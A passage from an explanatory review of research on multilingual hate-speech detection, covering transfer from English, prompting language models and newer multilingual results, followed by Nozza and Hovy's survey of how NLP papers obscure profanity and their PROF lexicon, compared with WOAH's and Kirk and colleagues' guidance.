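Starting with a small training set also protects labellers, because reading hate speech can harm them. About 42% of the posts in the Italian dataset are hateful. Stopping at 200 training examples instead of 2,000 would spare labellers roughly 750 hateful tweets, but would lower the Italian-only model's macro-F1 by 0.06.

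Choosing and testing a model also requires labelled posts, so the real reduction in labelling is smaller. For most of the languages, the team used 500 more labelled posts to choose the best version of each model and another 2,000 to test it. A project that labelled only 200 posts in total could not reliably tell whether its detector worked. The team acknowledges this extra labelling, but the experiments don't show how small those additional sets could be.

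### English data as a supplement

MilaNLP applied the fourth recommendation to Italian on a larger scale in *HATE-ITA* (Nozza, Bianchi and Attanasio, 2022), which combined 177,749 English posts with a few thousand Italian tweets about women and immigrants. Multilingual models trained on both languages scored between 0.80 and 0.83 on Italian tweets, compared with between 0.52 and 0.57 when trained only on the English data.

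The contribution of the English data is less clear. The best model trained only on Italian scored 0.67, but in 2021 Nozza had obtained 0.777 and 0.808 from Italian-only training, using the same kind of model with a separate version for each target. Another Italian-only model in *HATE-ITA* scored 0.40, barely above the 0.37 for always choosing the more common class. The Italian-only models were probably weaker than they could have been, which makes the English data look more valuable.

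The Italian functional tests provide better evidence. The largest HATE-ITA model scored 0.77 on them, while the Italian-only model in the data-efficiency study reached 0.48 after training on 2,000 tweets. English data covers more groups and more kinds of abuse than the Italian contests did, so it may help most with posts unlike those in the Italian training set. Part of the benefit may also come from style, because some of the English data is sentences people wrote to fool detectors, much like the test cases.

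The largest model also correctly gave the washing-machine tweet only a 0.2% probability of being hateful. It gave a probability of 92.5% to a sentence that used the same two words to insult a woman directly. These examples are hand-picked, but they show that a model can learn to distinguish the two uses once it has Italian data.

### Prompting a language model

Prompting a language model for the label requires no fine-tuning, which is attractive for languages with little support in existing tools. Perspective, Google's widely used toxicity detector, covers 18 languages but not Urdu, according to *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026).

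Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy (2023), in *Respectful or Toxic?*, studied how well language models detect hate speech when prompted. For older models such as BERT, they added "This text is" after the post and compared the probabilities of two next words, one for hate and one for harmless text. Of the 25 word pairs they tried, "respectful" and "toxic" worked best on average. They then asked newer models, trained to follow instructions, to classify each post as respectful or toxic.

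The best of these, Google's FLAN-T5, scored 0.57 on Italian and 0.63 on Spanish, below the 0.80 and 0.75 of Nozza's fine-tuned models. On English, FLAN-T5 scored higher, 0.65 to 0.42, but mainly because the fine-tuned model did poorly. In 2021 Nozza had traced that model's weakness to lexical overfitting on hashtags such as #SendThemBack, which the organisers had used to collect the tweets. A prompted model can't overfit in this way because it isn't trained on the dataset.

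FLAN-T5's earlier training had included detecting toxic language. The word "toxic" in the prompt also affects what the scores mean. Because it covers many posts that are merely rude, the scores measure detection of something closer to offensive language than to hate speech. The team didn't search for the best pair of words for FLAN-T5, and the model might have scored higher with another pair.

### Newer models and more languages

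Language models have improved greatly since 2021, so the finding that transfer fails might now be out of date. The broadest recent test is *When Does Hate Transfer?* by Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026). They fine-tuned Llama 3, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, separately on each of 14 languages and tested every version on all 14. They used about 9,000 training posts per language where enough data existed. They also prompted several models without fine-tuning them. The table gives macro-F1 for three languages related to English.

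| Model | French | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, fine-tuned in the test language | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned on English | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 (instruction-following version), prompted | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

Transfer from English no longer fails as it did on Italian misogyny, but it still scores 16 to 21 points lower than training in the test language. It also has little advantage over prompting, and on Spanish and German, prompting the instruction-following version of Llama 3 gave better results than fine-tuning on thousands of English posts. Fine-tuning in the test language beat every prompted model in all 14 languages.

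English is often not the best language to transfer from. On Persian, the English-trained model scored 0.56, while the Arabic-trained and Persian-trained models both scored 0.80. On Hindi, the Urdu-trained and Hindi-trained models both scored 0.85. The Persian result is partly due to a shortage of data, because the Persian training set had only 2,060 posts and the Arabic one about 9,000. The Persian result was also less stable than the Urdu one. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma 4, a smaller model from Google, the Arabic-trained model scored 0.75 on Persian and the Persian-trained one 0.82, while the Urdu result replicated.

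Across all pairs, transfer tended to work better between similar languages, but the rank correlation was only 0.46 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), so similarity leaves much unexplained. The researchers also read individual posts and found that open insults transferred more easily than hate that depends on local knowledge. A Spanish-trained model caught Chinese posts that used crude insults against feminists, but missed one that belittled women by invoking an emperor's downfall at the hands of his consort's family. A Korean-trained model did better on posts that relied on such knowledge. Bokaei and colleagues suggest that shared culture may explain this, but they didn't measure it and treat it as a hypothesis.

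Training on groups of related languages that transferred well to each other raised scores modestly, by 0 to 6 points, compared with training on each language alone. These gains average about 3 points per language, although the average given in the paper's text is 5.62. Merging all 14 languages without balancing them raised the Spanish score by 5 points but lowered the Persian and Malay scores by 16 each.

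The study can't show whether Nozza's finding still holds, because it doesn't include Italian or separate hate against women from other hate. In Nozza's 2021 experiments, a model trained on English and Spanish scored 0.706 on Italian tweets about immigrants but 0.440 on those about women. When Nozza merged the two targets for training and testing, the score was 0.513, which hid this difference. An average score of 0.74 on Spanish in 2026 could likewise hide a weakness on misogyny.

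Most of the 14 test sets are also about half hateful, a much higher share than moderators face. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. It would score 0.90 on a balanced test. Among 10,000 posts of which 100 are hateful, it would flag 90 hateful posts and 990 harmless ones, so only one flag in 12 would be right. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tests GPT-5.1 and existing detectors more realistically, on representative samples of posts in each language.

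## The survey of profanity in published papers

Readers can understand Nozza's finding about "porca p*ttana" only if they see the phrase, and much other research on hate speech also depends on quotation. A researcher who quotes a slur adds another copy of it to the internet, whereas a biologist can describe a virus without spreading it. Nozza and Hovy write that reporting on hateful language is "almost equivalent to producing it".

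Context normally makes clear that a scientist is mentioning a slur and not using it. But papers in the field are free to read online, where a quotation can lose its context and may reach people who know nothing about the research, or end up in a language model's training data. Nozza and Hovy don't estimate how much papers add to such data, but it is probably very little, since these models are trained on a large part of the public web. Harm to readers is the stronger concern, particularly for those who belong to the group a slur targets or who have suffered abuse.

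People who learned English as a foreign language also may not recognise a profanity with letters missing, because schools don't teach these words. Neither Nozza nor Hovy is a native speaker, and both have had this problem. A search engine is little help, because a reader has to guess the word before searching for it. Readers unfamiliar with the history of racism in America also have little chance of recognising certain slurs from their first and last letters.

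Nozza and Hovy considered several ways to present profanity in papers. Printing it in full is accurate but forces it on every reader. A team working on Nepali social media had instead chosen examples without profanities. The objection to this is that researchers have a duty to show hate speech as severe as it is, and euphemisms can't convey its hostility. A content warning alone lets people stop reading, but it shuts anyone who doesn't want to read slurs out of hate speech research. The last option is obfuscation, which keeps the shape of a word and lets interested readers reconstruct it. Nozza and Hovy call this the best compromise, though not an ideal one.

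### What the survey counted

To find out how researchers handle profanity in their papers, Nozza and Hovy went through the 2021 proceedings of three natural language processing conferences (ACL, EACL and EMNLP) and of WOAH. They searched for "*" and "#", which authors use to replace letters. Where the proceedings didn't come as a single file, they looked for words such as "hate" or "toxic" in titles and abstracts. For each paper that contained a profanity, they noted the language of the examples and whether the authors warned readers.

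They report surveying 150 papers, but this number may be wrong. Their table gives 67 for ACL, 15 for EACL, 11 for EMNLP and 57 for WOAH, which add up to 150. According to the caption, these are papers that use obfuscation, but according to the column heading, they are obfuscated profanities. The column heading is more plausible. In the reference list, the 24th WOAH paper starts on page 220 of the proceedings. At that rate, 57 papers would fill more than 500 pages, which is unlikely for a workshop. If the table counts profanities, the survey probably covered fewer than 150 papers, but it is unclear how many.

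The search method also limits the findings. A paper that prints every profanity in full has no star inside a word, so the search would miss it unless the symbol appeared elsewhere. Nozza and Hovy list 17 papers that hid nothing, but one dates from 2020, outside the period of the survey, and they don't explain how they found the others, so the survey can't show how often papers print profanities in full. Nozza and Hovy also concluded that authors always use the star, but a search for two symbols would overlook dashes, blacked-out words and placeholders.

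### No shared rule

Even with these limits, the survey shows clearly that researchers had no common practice. They hid the letters of the most frequent profanity, or of longer words built on it, in at least four ways:

| What the authors hid | Result |
|---|---|
| The first vowel | f*ck |
| Two letters | f**k |
| Everything after the first letter | f*** |
| The first letter | *uck |

Hiding vowels was the most common method, but some authors switched methods within a single paper. One team hid the vowel of a vulgar word in one place and wrote "pu**y" in another, which a reader could take for "putty". Another paper kept only the first letters of two slurs, which made the quoted sentence impossible to understand. Some authors also made typing errors, inserting a star without deleting the vowel it should have replaced, and a reader might take the result for an unfamiliar word.

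Authors also disagreed about which words to hide. Some put asterisks in "dumb" and "queer", which aren't vulgar but can be used as insults. Others hid a racial slur but printed a sexist one in full in the same paper.

Profanities in languages other than English usually appeared in full. Nozza and Hovy suspect that authors found them less hurtful than English ones. They cite psychological research which found that people have stronger bodily reactions to taboo words in their first language than in a second. If that is the reason, the practice fails to protect the readers most affected, such as Italians reading an Italian profanity.

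Fewer than 20% of the papers had a content warning. Authors put it before the abstract, after the abstract, in a footnote on the first page, or under the table of offensive examples, where many readers would see it too late. Most papers with a warning didn't hide any letters in the profanities, so their authors seem to have treated the warning as a substitute. Nozza and Hovy recommend both replacing letters with asterisks and adding an italic warning at the end of the abstract. They accept unaltered memes and other images from the internet if the first page carries a warning.

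### How PROF works

As a common standard, Nozza and Hovy propose PROF (short for Profanity ObFuscation), a table of profanities with software that hides and reveals them. Suppose a paper had quoted the mild English verb "screw" in its vulgar sense. It would go through these steps:

1. The starting list consists of the English profanities from the survey. There were 37 different ones, which became 50 entries because a word gets a separate entry for each part of speech. "Screw" would get one as a verb.
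2. Replacing the first vowel with a star gives "scr*w". In a compound such as "feminazi", the star replaces the first vowel of the offensive part, "nazi".
3. The entry records the full word, the starred form, the language, the part of speech and a link to BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary that groups words by meaning. A reader puzzled by the starred form can follow the link to a definition.
4. BabelNet also supplies words for related concepts in French, German, Italian and Spanish. A translation program would give one exact equivalent, whereas BabelNet gives many, including unsuitable ones. For "screw" these include the Italian "avvitare", which mainly means to fasten something with a screw.
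5. A lexicon of hurtful words serves as a filter, which should remove "avvitare".
6. Native speakers check what is left. They delete every word that isn't unambiguously profane, so they would catch "avvitare" if it had passed the filter. They also add popular profanities that are missing, four on average.

PROF has 203 entries: 50 in English, 48 in Spanish, 44 in French, 42 in Italian and 19 in German. An author can run the software on a sentence or a whole manuscript, and a reader can use it to restore the hidden words. This matters for replication because researchers need the original wording to test a detector on a paper's examples.

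The check for ambiguity covered only the four languages added through BabelNet. The English "screw" would fail it because the word also has an inoffensive meaning, as in "screw the shelf to the wall". Knowing the part of speech wouldn't help, because the word can be a verb in either sense. Authors would therefore still need to check what the software had changed. The native speakers were colleagues aged 25 to 35 with experience in computational linguistics, and they may not have known insults common in other generations or regions.

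### Middle letters, placeholders and invented posts

WOAH's own policy on offensive examples recommends starring the middle letters of slurs and swear words, putting a warning before any offensive content, and limiting the number of examples, particularly in papers that present new keyword lists. The organisers generally prefer invented posts to real ones, to protect privacy. Anyone can search for the exact words of a real post and find its author, and starring one word doesn't prevent this because the rest is still searchable. The organisers concede that researchers might invent posts that suit their argument, even unintentionally, and suggest asking colleagues to check them.

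Starring the middle letters hides more of a word but makes it harder to identify:

| First vowel (PROF) | Middle letters (WOAH) |
|---|---|
| sh*t | s**t |
| sl*t | s**t |
| b*tch | b***h |

Two different words can become identical under WOAH's rule. The policy allows for this by giving authors some discretion, as long as the word stays recognisable, and one of its five examples hides only one letter. PROF's rule makes the word easier to work out. Readers who know that the star replaces a vowel have five letters to try, or six with "y", while two stars that can replace any letter leave 26 × 26 = 676 combinations. But readers can rely on this only if all authors follow the same rule, and even then "sl*t" could also be "slat", "slit" or "slot".

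Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, are stricter. They think it is safest to print no harmful examples, and accept them only where the argument needs them. Authors can then use placeholders, as in "that [IDENTITY] is a [SLUR]", which show how the sentence works without repeating abuse of a particular group. Grey type or a watermark can also show that the words aren't the authors' own. The team wants to protect the people the examples describe as well as readers. A paper that repeats a stereotype without comment may reinforce it, and researchers from outside the group may come to treat the abuse as abstract data.

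They also propose HarmCheck, a checklist that authors fill in with short statements. Authors describe the following:

- which people the research could harm, and how they reduced the risk
- where readers find a content warning
- how the paper separates harmful examples from the authors' own text
- where the examples come from and, if they contain false claims, how the paper corrects them
- how they protected the dignity and privacy of the people in the data

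The warning should come at least a page before the first harmful example. Nozza and Hovy's own paper doesn't do this, because a table of starred quotations appears on the same page as the warning. In one of their case studies, Kirk and colleagues applied the checklist to a paper on hateful emoji that had starred the first vowel of profanities, so PROF's rule was already in use. The rule doesn't work for emoji, because a star would hide the whole character.

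The best choice depends on whether a paper's argument concerns a particular word. A sentence such as "I don't hate [IDENTITY]" is enough to explain how a test of negation works. But if Nozza had replaced the Italian interjection with "[SLUR]", readers couldn't have understood why the detectors failed. She printed it in full in 2021, explaining in a footnote that she wanted non-native speakers to understand it. In 2023, she and Hovy listed her 2021 paper among those that hid no profanity. PROF addresses the same concern by letting readers look up the hidden word.

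### Does starring protect readers?

Nozza and Hovy did no experiment with readers, so they didn't test whether people recognise a word more easily, or find it less hurtful, when only its first vowel is missing. They cite a 2015 dissertation on how readers respond to obscured swearing, and report that such words still convey negative emotion. This helps researchers who want to show how hostile a post is, but it weakens the claim that stars protect readers.

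The case for readability is also incomplete. One of their examples of a word that is hard to recognise, "p*cker", already follows the first-vowel rule, as does a Danish slur they mention. For such words, readers depend more on the lookup table than on the choice of letter. Readers have to know that the table exists, and the word has to be among its 203 entries. The table covers five languages, and Danish isn't one of them.

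The table also puts every listed profanity on the open web in full, which the stars are meant to prevent, and anyone can use the software to undo the stars. For readers this is a reasonable compromise, because they see a word only if they choose to reveal it. It is harder to reconcile with the worry about training data, since a program that collects web pages could collect the table too.

Replacing letters with stars does nothing about hate speech that contains no profanity, such as "Immigrants are parasites." One of the quotations that Nozza and Hovy star calls for a woman's rape, and it is just as threatening with a vowel missing. They acknowledge that readers differ in what offends them and that the worst racial slurs are far less acceptable than common swear words, yet PROF uses a single star for both.

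The evidence for the alternatives is no better. Kirk and colleagues based their advice on research practices they knew, without surveying others or testing the advice on readers. They cite a study suggesting that trigger warnings can reinforce harm, but judge that the benefits of warning readers probably outweigh this. A fairly simple direct test would be to show native and non-native speakers the same posts uncensored, with each kind of starring, and with placeholders, then ask them to identify the words and rate their distress.

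### Upkeep and current rules

An early version of Nozza and Hovy's *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing* (2022) described PROF as a community project that would grow with the research that used it. In the 2023 version, they also promised to maintain its online repository and asked other researchers to submit new words. It is unclear how well the repository has been maintained, how many words researchers have submitted, or how many authors use PROF.

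The main conferences don't require papers to obscure profanities or warn readers about them. Their shared peer-review system, ACL Rolling Review, has authors complete a checklist on responsible research. Authors must state how they checked their data for offensive content and whether they warned participants, such as labellers, about risks, but no item covers how a paper prints profanities or whether it warns readers.

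According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), EMNLP 2025 and later ACL conferences publish the completed checklist with each accepted paper. This lets readers see how authors interpreted the questions, but it doesn't fill the gap in the form. In the earlier version of the checklist that appeared with their 2023 paper, Nozza and Hovy marked the question about offensive content "not applicable", although their data consisted of profanities.

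WOAH goes further than the main conferences. In the *Third Call for Papers* for its October 2026 meeting, the organisers tell authors to follow the workshop's policies, which have included the advice on stars, warnings and invented posts. Neither the call nor the conference checklist mentions PROF.
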